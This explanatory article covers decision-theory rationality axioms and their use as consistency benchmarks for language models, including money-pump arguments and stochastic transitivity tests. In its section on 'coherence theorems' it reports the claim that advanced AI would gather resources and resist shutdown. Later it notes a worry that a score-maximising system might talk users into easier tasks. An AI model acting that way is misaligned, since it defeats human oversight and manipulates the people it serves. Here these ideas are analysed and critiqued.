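# Rationality axioms as benchmarks for AI: what consistency tests can and cannot show

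## What are rationality axioms, and why test an AI against them?

Rationality axioms are conditions on a set of preferences. They come from decision theory, the branch of philosophy and economics that studies the reasoning behind choices. The best known is transitivity, the condition that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Such an axiom concerns only how preferences fit together, not what the options are or which of them deserves choosing. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a chooser who satisfies four such axioms behaves exactly as if it assigned a number to every outcome and always chose the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Psychologists and economists have tested people against the axioms for decades. Since about 2023 researchers have run the same tests on AI systems, chiefly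 language models, the text-producing programs behind services such as ChatGPT.

### Checking answers without an answer key

Most AI benchmarks compare a system's answers with an answer key. But people also ask AI systems many questions that have no answer key yet, or may never have one, such as what will happen next year or how much risk a pension saver should take. A tester can still ask several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent with each other.

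Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general method. In their example, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since no team can win the cup without doing so. If it gives 40% instead, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. An examiner who knows nothing about football can tell this, but can't tell which forecast is wrong. The method is to find a relation between questions that guarantees a relation between their true answers, then search for cases where the model's answers break it. One such case proves that the model is inconsistent, but proving that it is consistent is much harder, because the next question might always be the one that breaks the relation.

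The researchers tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level. If a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing about the game, so the engine's evaluation should not change either. Its evaluations, which run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, differed between equivalent boards by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. In the worst examples, the player's estimated winning chances changed by up to 69%. Language models did worse. GPT-4 forecast slower sporting records for later years than for earlier ones, and GPT-3.5-turbo, in the role of a judge, sometimes granted bail only after the researchers had added a felony to the defendant's record. Those two models are now several generations old, and their failure rates are out of date. The chess result remains more relevant because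 it shows that a system can be extremely strong at a task and still make blunders a beginner would spot.

Fluri and colleagues assume that each question has a true answer, even if nobody knows it yet, but preferences aren't true or false. If a model takes a safe $20 over a gamble, that choice doesn't make it right or wrong about any fact about the gamble. A clash among preferences therefore shows that no single objective could have produced them all, not that one of them is false. Making this precise takes a few definitions.

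### Lotteries, preferences and the four axioms

A preference relation is a set of pairwise comparisons. A ≿ B means that the chooser regards A as at least as good as B. If A ≿ B but not B ≿ A, the chooser strictly prefers A to B. If both hold, the chooser is indifferent between them, written A ~ B.

A lottery, or gamble, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome, and the outcomes of a lottery can themselves be lotteries, as when the winner of a coin toss gets a raffle ticket.

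A utility function u gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The expected utility of a lottery L is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

If utility equalled dollars, the lottery above would be worth 50 + 90 + 40 = 180, but it usually doesn't. According to the section *Preferences and Utility* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, most people would rather have a million dollars than a coin toss between nothing and two million, although both have the same average payout.

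The four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms are below. The examples use three holiday destinations from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), and the chooser likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both. Offered Bangkok or Cardiff, the chooser picks one or counts them equal, and never answers that the two don't compare.
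- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. Cardiff beats Bangkok and Bangkok beats Amsterdam, so Cardiff beats Amsterdam.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then for some probability p the chooser is indifferent between B and a lottery giving A with probability p and C otherwise. Some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the consolation prize, is exactly as good as Bangkok for sure.
- Independence: if A ≿ B, then for any C and any p, a lottery giving A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as the same lottery with B in place of A. A coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home beats a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home.

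Continuity, which looks the most technical of these axioms, implies that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, is worth accepting for some gain. Many people reject this and say they would not accept any chance of death in exchange for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the same people would cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill.

### From the axioms to numbers, and back

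Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about a chooser's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. The preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries A and B, A ≿ B exactly when the expected utility EU(A) ≥ EU(B). Decision theorists call a result of this form a representation theorem.

The easy direction to prove is that a chooser who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because numbers are ordered. Continuity holds because, when B ranks between A and C, the expected utility of a mix of A and C rises continuously from u(C) to u(A) as the probability p of A goes from 0 to 1, so it equals u(B) at some p. Independence holds because, if A and B are each mixed with the same C, C's contribution cancels and the expected utilities of the two mixtures differ by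 p × [EU(A) − EU(B)], so mixing can't reverse the preference. A test failure is therefore informative because a chooser who breaks an axiom has preferences that no utility function fits.

The other half of the proof builds the numbers. Pick the best and the worst outcome. By continuity, every other outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between those two, and the chance of the best outcome in that lottery becomes the outcome's utility. Now take any lottery at all. By independence, one can swap each of its prizes for the matching best-or-worst lottery without changing how the chooser feels about the whole. Multiply out the probabilities and the entire thing collapses into a single chance of getting the best outcome. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the chooser prefers more of it to less. (Multiplying out assumes that the chooser cares only about final probabilities, and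 gets no thrill from a gamble inside a gamble. The textbook makes this an axiom of its own, nicknamed "no fun in gambling".)

Scoring the worst outcome 0 and the best 1 is a convention. If we multiply every utility by the same positive number and add a constant, the new function predicts the same choices, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Choices therefore determine utility only up to scale and origin, so no outcome has an absolute utility, and one chooser's numbers can't be compared with another's without further assumptions. If researchers fit utilities to two language models and an outcome scores 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other, it doesn't follow that the first model cares about it more.

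Here is the machinery at work on small sums. A chooser who likes more money better than less is indifferent between $20 for sure and a gamble with a 60% chance of $30 and a 40% chance of $10. Set u($30) = 1 and u($10) = 0. Then

u($20) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

The gamble pays $22 on average, so this chooser gives up $2 of average payout for certainty. Suppose the next choice is between option X, an even chance of $20 or $10, and option Y, a 28% chance of $30 and a 72% chance of $10. The expected utility of X is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and that of Y is 0.28, so the predicted choice is X, even though Y pays more on average ($15.60 against $15). If we had started from u($10) = 1 and u($30) = 5, u($20) would have been 3.4 and the expected utilities 2.20 and 2.12, which give the same prediction.

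Suppose the chooser takes Y anyway. We can identify the mistake without deciding how cautious a person ought to be. The chooser called $20 and the original gamble equally good. Replacing the $20 in X with that gamble turns X into a 30% chance of $30 and a 70% chance of $10, which is plainly better than Y. If independence holds, the two answers are inconsistent. A bolder chooser, who is indifferent when the original gamble offers only a 50% chance of $30, has u($20) = 0.5 and takes Y (0.28 against 0.25). That chooser is just as consistent as a more cautious one who takes X.

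### What a language model does when it answers

The theorem is about a chooser with settled preferences, but a language model has probabilities over tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, uses them to draw one token at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same model can pick gamble 1 on one run and gamble 2 on the next.

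A setting called temperature controls how much the draw varies. The software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Suppose the token "1" scores one point higher than the token "2", ignoring all other tokens. At temperature 1 the model answers "1" about 73% of the time, at temperature 0.5 about 88%, and near temperature zero practically always. So how firm a model's preference looks depends partly on a setting that whoever runs the model can change.

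Training also affects the answers, so the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model are separate subjects for testing. A base model has learned only to continue text, and it treats a question about gambles as more text to continue. When Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) offered gambles to Meta's Llama models in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, one base model wrote that it chose gamble 1, then gamble 2, then neither, then that it couldn't choose. The researchers ended up restricting answers to a single token. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests, so it usually just answers. But that training also pushes its answers towards what its developers consider helpful and safe, which may well include an attitude to gambling.

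Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write intermediate text before answering. A single-token answer leaves no room for this. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) cites work by Tak and colleagues, who found that language models widely violated the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms but complied substantially better when they used more reasoning tokens. A test result therefore applies to a model at particular settings and may not hold if those settings change.

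### The case for axioms as benchmarks

Song and colleagues call a decision process rational if some utility function describes its responses well, and they give three reasons for testing transitivity in particular. First, transitivity is a norm, because a chooser with circular preferences is open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave it where it started with less money. Second, the test reveals structure in a model's answers where no answer is right or wrong. Third, they argue that people who use an AI's advice benefit from knowing whether the advice has this structure, since its value depends partly on what they believe about the system.

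The money-pump worry applies to a system that trades or acts repeatedly on its preferences, and much less to a chatbot that gives one opinion and doesn't retain it. The argument from structure applies to both. If someone asks an assistant to compare three mortgages two at a time and the answers form a cycle, no mortgage ranks first, so the assistant has in effect recommended nothing. The benefit to users sounds plausible, but Song and colleagues don't measure whether people make better decisions when they know a model's transitivity record.

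Andrews makes a more ambitious argument, which rests on the "if and only if" in the theorems. Most consistency benchmarks are collections of selected checks, and a model that passes them all might fail the next one somebody thinks of. For example, a model that puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the chance of no rain at 40% passes a check that the two add up to 100%. The same model might put the chance of rain with wind at 70%, even though rain with wind can't be more likely than rain, and a benchmark with only the first check would miss the error. A full set of axioms avoids this problem because its conditions are necessary and sufficient. If a body of answers satisfies them, some objective explains all of those answers, and no further test of the same answers can show them to be irrational by that standard.

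Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers preferences over every possible lottery, but an examiner can ask only a finite number of questions. Andrews notes that continuity places no restriction on choices among a finite set of options. If a chooser refuses a gamble at a 60% chance of winning and takes it at 61%, a point of indifference could lie in between. Andrews therefore builds on related theorems for finite data, which cover probability estimates, spending choices and investments under uncertainty.

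A short transitivity test is also easy to pass by luck. Three options make three pairs, and there are eight ways to answer them if ties are not allowed. Only two of the eight are cycles, so a chooser who tosses a coin for every answer passes three times out of four. With five options there are ten pairs and 1,024 ways to answer, of which only 120 form a ranking, so the coin-tosser passes less than 12% of the time. Language models are far better subjects than people for longer tests. A hundred options make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. No volunteer would sit through that, but a model can answer thousands of machine-written questions cheaply, and no human has to mark them.

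An axiom test, however long, doesn't measure whether a model's objective is good. Andrews points out that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals. An agent that always takes the smallest sum of money on offer is as consistent as one that always takes the largest. Andrews therefore proposes axiom tests as an addition to other forms of evaluation and training.

### Consistent answers, preferences and good reasoning

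Someone who says that a model "is rational" after a test like this could mean that its answers are consistent, that it has preferences, or that it reasons well. The tests provide much stronger evidence about some of these claims than about others.

These tests directly measure consistency, which is a property of a set of answers. Even a very simple mechanism can be consistent. Suppose a program chooses between pairs of holiday destinations by always picking the name that comes first in the alphabet. Its choices are complete and transitive, and a utility function that gives higher numbers to earlier names describes them perfectly, but few people would say that the program likes the destinations it picks.

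Whether the alphabet program has preferences depends on what a preference is. In the revealed-preference tradition popular among economists, a preference is just a pattern of choice, and on that view the program has them. Most philosophers and decision theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choices. The same disagreement applies to utility, which some treat as a real quantity, such as strength of desire, and others as a convenient summary of behaviour. The theorem is compatible with either reading. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledges that the utilities and probabilities derived from an agent's choices need not match its actual desires and beliefs, but suggests that a match is often the best explanation of why the representation fits.

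When we make that inference about people, we rely on much else that we know about them. Other explanations are harder to rule out for a language model. It may favour whichever option the prompt lists first, or it may be imitating a consistent character from its training text. To support the claim that a model has preferences, researchers need to show that the pattern in its choices survives changes that shouldn't matter. The alphabet program fails this test because renaming the destinations changes its ranking.

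Consistency is even weaker evidence of good reasoning. In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) distinguish rational behaviour (acting for the best expected outcome) from rational reasoning (drawing correct inferences). Behaviour is easier to assess because it is observable. Song and colleagues say explicitly that they study outputs and need not assume that AI models reason as humans do. They note that biologists have found transitive mate choices in fruit flies, though nobody thinks the flies reason their way to a ranking. Inconsistent answers don't prove bad reasoning either. A model can reason soundly about a problem and still answer differently on two runs because the options are nearly equal and random sampling decides between them.

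Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also point out that developers train language models to predict the next token, but people judge the output as they would judge human speech. An apparently irrational answer may therefore come from a model that does very well at what its training rewarded. This objection applies more to base models than to instruction-tuned ones, which developers have trained to give answers that people find useful. It also matters more to someone diagnosing the model than to someone using it, because the person with the three mortgages still has no recommendation, whatever the training objective was.

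## Is an agent that breaks the axioms irrational?

Counting a broken axiom as a mistake requires a reason. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem proves that no utility function fits the preferences of an agent that breaks one of the axioms, but it doesn't show why an agent should want a utility function. The traditional reason is that inconsistent preferences cost an agent money. This argument is much stronger for some axioms than for others.

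### The professor who pays $60 for nothing

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers C to A because it pays a lot more. She prefers B to C, and A to B, because the preferred job is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract.

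| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (full, $5,000) | C (assistant, $6,000) | $20 |
| 2 | C (assistant, $6,000) | B (associate, $5,500) | $40 |
| 3 | B (associate, $5,500) | A (full, $5,000) | $60 |

She liked every trade, and she now has the contract she started with and $60 less. The dean can begin again.

The story assumes that she will pay for each improvement, but her preferences may be real and still too weak to be worth any money. Gustafsson replies that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, and so would pay some price for it, perhaps a tiny one. The exploiter also needs only one payment. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI safety writer Yudkowsky (2017) describes a diner who pays one penny to swap mushroom pizza for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom.

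A more serious assumption is that the professor treats each offer as if it were the last. Suppose she knows all three in advance and reasons backwards. She would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave her with A and $60 poorer. She would rather stop at C, so she makes the first trade and refuses the second. The money pump fails, because she has paid only $20 and has a contract she prefers to her old one.

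Gustafsson accepts this and changes the order of the offers. The dean now proposes the following, and the talks end as soon as she accepts something:

1. Pay $20 and keep contract A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

If she refuses all three, she keeps A and pays nothing. But she prefers C to A, so she would accept the third offer. Refusing the second therefore leads to C, and since she prefers B to C, she would accept the second. Refusing the first therefore leads to B, and she would rather pay $20 for A than have B. This time, her foresight leads her to pay $20 to keep a contract she already had.

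She could resolve at the start to refuse every offer and then stick to the plan, which decision theorists call resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that when the third offer arrives she will still prefer C to A, so sticking to the plan means acting against her own preference. If making the plan changes her preferences, the dean fails, but only because those preferences are no longer cyclic. This reply assumes that a choice should be based only on the options still open, and much of what follows depends on that assumption.

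Gustafsson holds that preferences which would force a loss in some possible situation are defective in every situation, whether or not anyone is likely to meet such a dean. That is a reasonable view of ideal rationality, but an engineer will also want to know how often the situation comes up. Company boards, for example, decide by majority vote, which can produce a cycle even when each director's preferences are transitive. If one director ranks X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y, then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Companies put up with this because voting has other advantages and hardly anyone is in a position to exploit the cycle.

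### Options that don't compare

Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options, but not to find them impossible to compare. Philosophers call the second case a preferential gap. A small bonus can show the difference, as Thornley (2023) illustrates in *There are no coherence theorems*. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that.

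An agent with a gap can lose money through a series of trades. Suppose the egg's owner swaps it for the album, which she regards as no worse, and then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar, which she regards as no worse than the album. She is now a dollar down, but unlike the professor's preferences, hers didn't require her to make either trade. Thornley suggests that such an agent follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up the egg, she refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album.

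Thornley also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy would make it act against its preferences only if it ruled out B, as worse than A, while the agent preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent with foresight wouldn't have turned down A for a choice between two worse options.

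Gustafsson has a stronger pump for gaps, which doesn't depend on the owner's happening to make the wrong swap. She receives four offers in turn, and again the dealing stops when she accepts one:

1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Take the album in exchange for the egg.
4. Take the album in exchange for the egg and pay $1.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the egg for nothing. At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse, because the egg and the album minus $1 are incomparable to her. Refusing the third offer therefore risks paying $1 for the album she could have had free, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the album, so she would accept it as a precaution. The second offer is then a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks a $2 loss and can't lead to anything she prefers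 to the egg minus $1, so she accepts it and pays $1.

Thornley's policy defeats this pump too. If she has refused to pay $1 she won't pay $2, and if she has refused the free album she won't pay for it, so she can safely refuse the first offer. Gustafsson replies to such policies that the free album is gone by the fourth offer, and a lost opportunity is no reason to choose one way or the other. He may be right about what is rational, but someone could still build a machine that follows the policy, and it would lose no money. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) side with Thornley in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and add that many decision theorists don't think rationality requires completeness. The policy does need a memory of earlier refusals, which a chatbot that starts every conversation afresh doesn't have.

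An exploiter can pump the professor whether or not she can compare other options, so the argument against cycles of strict preference holds even without completeness. Transitivity in the theorem's sense also covers ties, so it requires more than the absence of such cycles. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent within each of the first two pairs, so her preferences break transitivity without forming a strict cycle. Pumping her requires a further assumption, for instance that even the smallest price always breaks a tie. A tester therefore has better grounds for calling a strict cycle a fault than for calling intransitive ties one.

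### The dispute over "coherence theorems"

Writers on AI safety usually use the money pump to support a prediction about machines. Yudkowsky describes a large family of "coherence theorems" that supposedly all show that an agent that isn't defeating its own aims must look as if it had consistent utilities and probabilities. Thornley reconstructs the argument that many writers have built on this idea. The first premise is that theorems show that any agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. The second is that advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies. The conclusion is that they will maximise expected utility. Those who accept this argument often infer that such systems will gather resources and resist being shut down.

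Thornley denies that any such theorems exist, and goes through the candidates. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, like the later ones by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey, connects axioms with utilities and doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky takes to be the real argument for expected utility, is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

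A commenter on Thornley's essay replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any state of the world to any other, and no round trip ever costs it money overall. If it would pay to go from state 1 to state 2, and from 2 to 3, then it must demand money to go from 3 back to 1, since otherwise the round trip would lose it money. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. The commenter granted that an agent with a price for every move already has complete preferences. The two agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or had just left an assumption unstated. Yudkowsky admits in a footnote to his essay that its demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a "coherence theorem" ought to exist, not proofs.

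A weaker form of the prediction is still defensible. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that these arguments show a pressure on AI systems, which leaves open how far the pressure takes them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it may not take them very far, because for many utility functions no agent could feasibly compute choices that satisfy all the axioms. Yudkowsky agrees that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but suggests that a very capable machine may still look consistent to us because we wouldn't be able to spot its errors. Fluri and colleagues found inconsistencies in a superhuman chess engine, which is some evidence against this.

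### Allais's gambles and Ellsberg's urn

The independence axiom has the most famous counterexamples, and many people whose choices violate it in these cases don't want to be corrected. The economist Maurice Allais asked about gambles like the following, which are easier to picture as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
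| L2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| L4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, but no utility function can fit both preferences. L1 and L2 pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do L3 and L4. On the other eleven tickets, the choice between L1 and L2 is identical to the choice between L3 and L4. If the utility of nothing is 0, preferring L1 to L2 means that u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m), so 0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m). Preferring L4 to L3 means the reverse, that 0.10 u($5m) > 0.11 u($1m).

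Yudkowsky turns a simplified version into a money pump. A coin toss decides whether the player gets to play, and a switch sets the prize to either a sure $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million. Before the toss, the player is comparing a 50% chance of $1 million with a 45% chance of $5 million, and pays a penny to set the switch to the latter. If the player wins the toss, the $1 million becomes certain, and the player pays another penny to switch back. As with the dean's first scheme, a player who foresaw the second payment would not make the first.

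Gustafsson has a version that works against players with foresight. Suppose that someone with Allais's preferences owns a coin toss between L2 and L3. After the toss she would pay, say, $2 to swap L2 for L1, or to swap L3 for L4. So she can predict that she will pay $2 and hold, in effect, a coin toss between L1 and L4. That gives her the same chances she started with: 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. If the exploiter offers to go away for $1 before the toss, she should accept, which means paying $1 to keep a gamble she already owned.

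People who defend Allais's pattern usually say that certainty has a value of its own. Someone who picks L2 and wins nothing will regret giving up a certain $1 million, while someone who picks L4 and wins nothing knew that was likely. If those two outcomes differ, the algebra above is wrong to give both a utility of 0. Yudkowsky concedes that feelings about certainty can matter, but doubts that a minute of comfort is worth giving up a good chance of another $4 million. This defence applies to a machine only if the machine would feel regret or is choosing on behalf of a person who would.

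In Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red than if it is black. They would also rather win $100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. The first preference suggests that they think black is less likely than red, and the second suggests that they think it is more likely. They seem to dislike not knowing the odds, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion.

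One defence is that a single number misrepresents what these people know, since the chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. A cautious person might compare the worst cases. Red has a one-in-three chance and black has zero, while "black or yellow" has at worst two in three and "red or yellow" has one in three. That rule is clear, and it recommends both of the popular choices. It also makes sense for anyone who suspects that whoever filled the urn wants them to lose.

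Gustafsson's pump works here as well. Take a coin toss between the two unpopular bets, on black and on "red or yellow". Whatever colour is drawn, exactly one of those bets wins, so the toss gives a 50% chance of $100. The same is true of a toss between the two popular bets, so swapping the unpopular bets for the popular ones doesn't change the owner's chance of winning. Again she would pay a fee for that swap later, so she pays a smaller fee now to avoid it. She can avoid both fees by deciding beforehand to keep what she has and then doing so. As with the professor, the argument works only if past plans carry no weight. Someone can therefore stand by Allais's or Ellsberg's choices without losing money, but must sometimes keep to a plan that they would by then prefer to drop.

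### When the list of options changes the options

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that we can't tell whether choices conflict without knowing what the chooser is trying to do. A polite guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl, but leaves the last one. The guest follows the same rule both times, because taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. But judged by the choices alone, the guest seems to prefer an apple to nothing and also nothing to an apple.

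The same thing can produce a cycle. In an example that Gustafsson discusses, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Staying at home makes them a coward only when the alternative is mountaineering. A tester who writes down "home" in both cases will record a broken axiom. If the tester writes down "home, and not a coward" and "home, and a coward" as separate options, the preferences form an ordinary ranking with four places.

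However, redescribing outcomes in this way can excuse any behaviour. The professor could say that "contract A after three trades" is a different thing from "contract A at the start", and her preferences would no longer form a cycle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function, even that of an "agent" that does nothing. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. It is rational to care about cowardice, but not about merely having made three trades. This seems right to me, but it still requires testers to judge what is worth caring about, which the axioms were supposed to make unnecessary.

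*What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) recounts Anand's argument against treating the transitivity of preferences as a matter of logic, like that of "longer than". Anand compares preferences to sports teams instead, since a lower-ranked team may have just the right line-up to beat the champions. Veit concludes that there is no one true theory of rationality that could settle the matter, and that whether transitivity belongs in a model depends on the model's purpose.

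In practice, how to interpret an AI test depends on how much the model can learn from the list of options. When a model chooses between a 60% chance of $30 and a sure $20, adding another gamble tells it very little about those two. But suppose a user asks an assistant whether to walk to the hospital or take the bus, and then asks whether to walk or call an ambulance. The second question suggests that the user may be seriously ill or hurt, so an assistant that had recommended walking should reconsider.

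### Should answers agree across roles and users?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that consistency across all of a language model's uses is the wrong goal. A person has one life to run, but the same model may draft a prosecutor's speech in one conversation and the defence's in the next. Even people have different aims as parents and as employees. Tools serve the aims of whoever is using them, and their users don't want them to pursue anything beyond the task. In narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort, so a single utility function may do no harm there. Across settings, they may have no fixed way to trade one aim against another, and a system that had one would push them towards choices they haven't made.

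Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see a danger in a system that compares its roles with each other. If a system scored its performance on whatever task it currently had and tried to maximise the sum of its scores over time, it would have a reason to talk its users into giving it easier tasks. The researchers instead propose a system that ranks outcomes fully within a given sequence of tasks but has no preference between sequences. They would build in these preferential gaps on purpose, though they admit that it's unclear how to do this at scale. A benchmark that pooled answers from every role would give such a system a lower score even when it was working as intended.

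The reply to this is that whoever takes the advice is harmed by its contradictions, whatever caused them. Suppose an investor owns fund A, and each switch between funds costs $50. The assistant, asked to act as a tax adviser, recommends fund C over A. A week later, asked to act as a retirement planner, it recommends B over C. Later still, with no assigned role, it recommends A over B. An investor who follows all three recommendations is back in fund A and $150 poorer. Her own goals may have been consistent, and nobody set out to exploit her. She couldn't have avoided the loss by planning ahead, because she had no way of predicting what the assistant would recommend next.

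The two positions are closer than they look, because the investor had one goal throughout and the roles were only different ways of asking about it. A tax adviser may reasonably look at tax alone, but then the recommendation should come with a warning that it leaves out everything else. If the same person asks about the same funds with the same goal and the same information, the overall recommendation should not change just because the job title in the prompt does. A retiree who needs the money next year, however, should get different advice about shares from a 25-year-old who won't touch it for decades. A tester who compares those two answers will find a conflict, but it harms neither user.

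## How can transitivity be tested when answers vary?

Transitivity is a condition on fixed preferences, but a language model's sampled answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model chooses A over B in 14 runs out of 20, B over C in 13, and C over A in 11. Those majorities form a cycle, but a fair coin could easily land heads 11 times out of 20. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which tests the transitivity of moral choices, does not treat such variation by itself as a sign of irrationality. But a tester needs a standard for how lopsided the choices must be before they count as a preference. Psychologists faced this problem decades ago when testing people, and the tests that researchers now run on language models come from their work.

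### Gambles built to produce a cycle

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky looked for conditions under which people's choices would reliably form a cycle. He used these five gambles, each of which pays nothing if the player loses.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
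| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed the chances of winning as black sectors on a disc, without numbers. Neighbouring gambles look about equally likely to win, so he expected some people to ignore the chances and take the bigger prize. The difference in chances between a and e is easy to see, so he expected the same people to take e for its better chance of winning. Anyone who chooses this way prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but also e to a. The rule behind these choices can be reasonable. For example, an employer might hire the applicant with the higher test score, but choose the more experienced one when the scores are within three points, because such a small gap could be measurement error. This rule can lead to the same kind of cycle.

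Tversky screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight whose choices tended to follow the pattern he predicted, and had each of them choose between every pair of options 20 times over five weeks. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight had a cycle in their majority choices. When he explained transitivity to the students afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

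Tversky counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. Write P(A,B) for the probability of choosing A when the options are A and B. Weak stochastic transitivity is then the condition that, for any three options,

if P(A,B) ≥ ½ and P(B,C) ≥ ½, then P(A,C) ≥ ½.

Choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity if and only if there is a utility function u such that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when the chooser picks A over B at least half the time.

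### A cycle made of good rankings

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), describe a doctoral student who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places three times a week. She picks the alumni centre over the business library 20 times out of 30, the library over the coffee shop 20 times out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times out of 30. Her majority choices form a cycle, so she fails weak stochastic transitivity. Yet each time she picks whichever place is nearer. She teaches next to the alumni centre (A) on Mondays, the library (B) on Wednesdays and the coffee shop (C) on Fridays, so her rankings on those days are ABC, BCA and CAB, each of which is transitive. The arithmetic is the same as for the three company directors whose votes produce a cycle.

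The mixture model of transitive preference allows for choosers like her. It describes each answer as if the chooser drew a ranking at random, with fixed probabilities, and followed it. P(A,B) is the total probability of the rankings that put A ahead of B.

This may sound as if it could excuse anything, but it limits the choice probabilities quite tightly. Suppose someone chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Then 10% of the rankings put B ahead of A, and 10% put C ahead of B. A ranking can't put C ahead of A without doing at least one of those things, so at most 20% of the rankings put C ahead of A. This person must therefore choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The general form is called the triangle inequality:

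P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1

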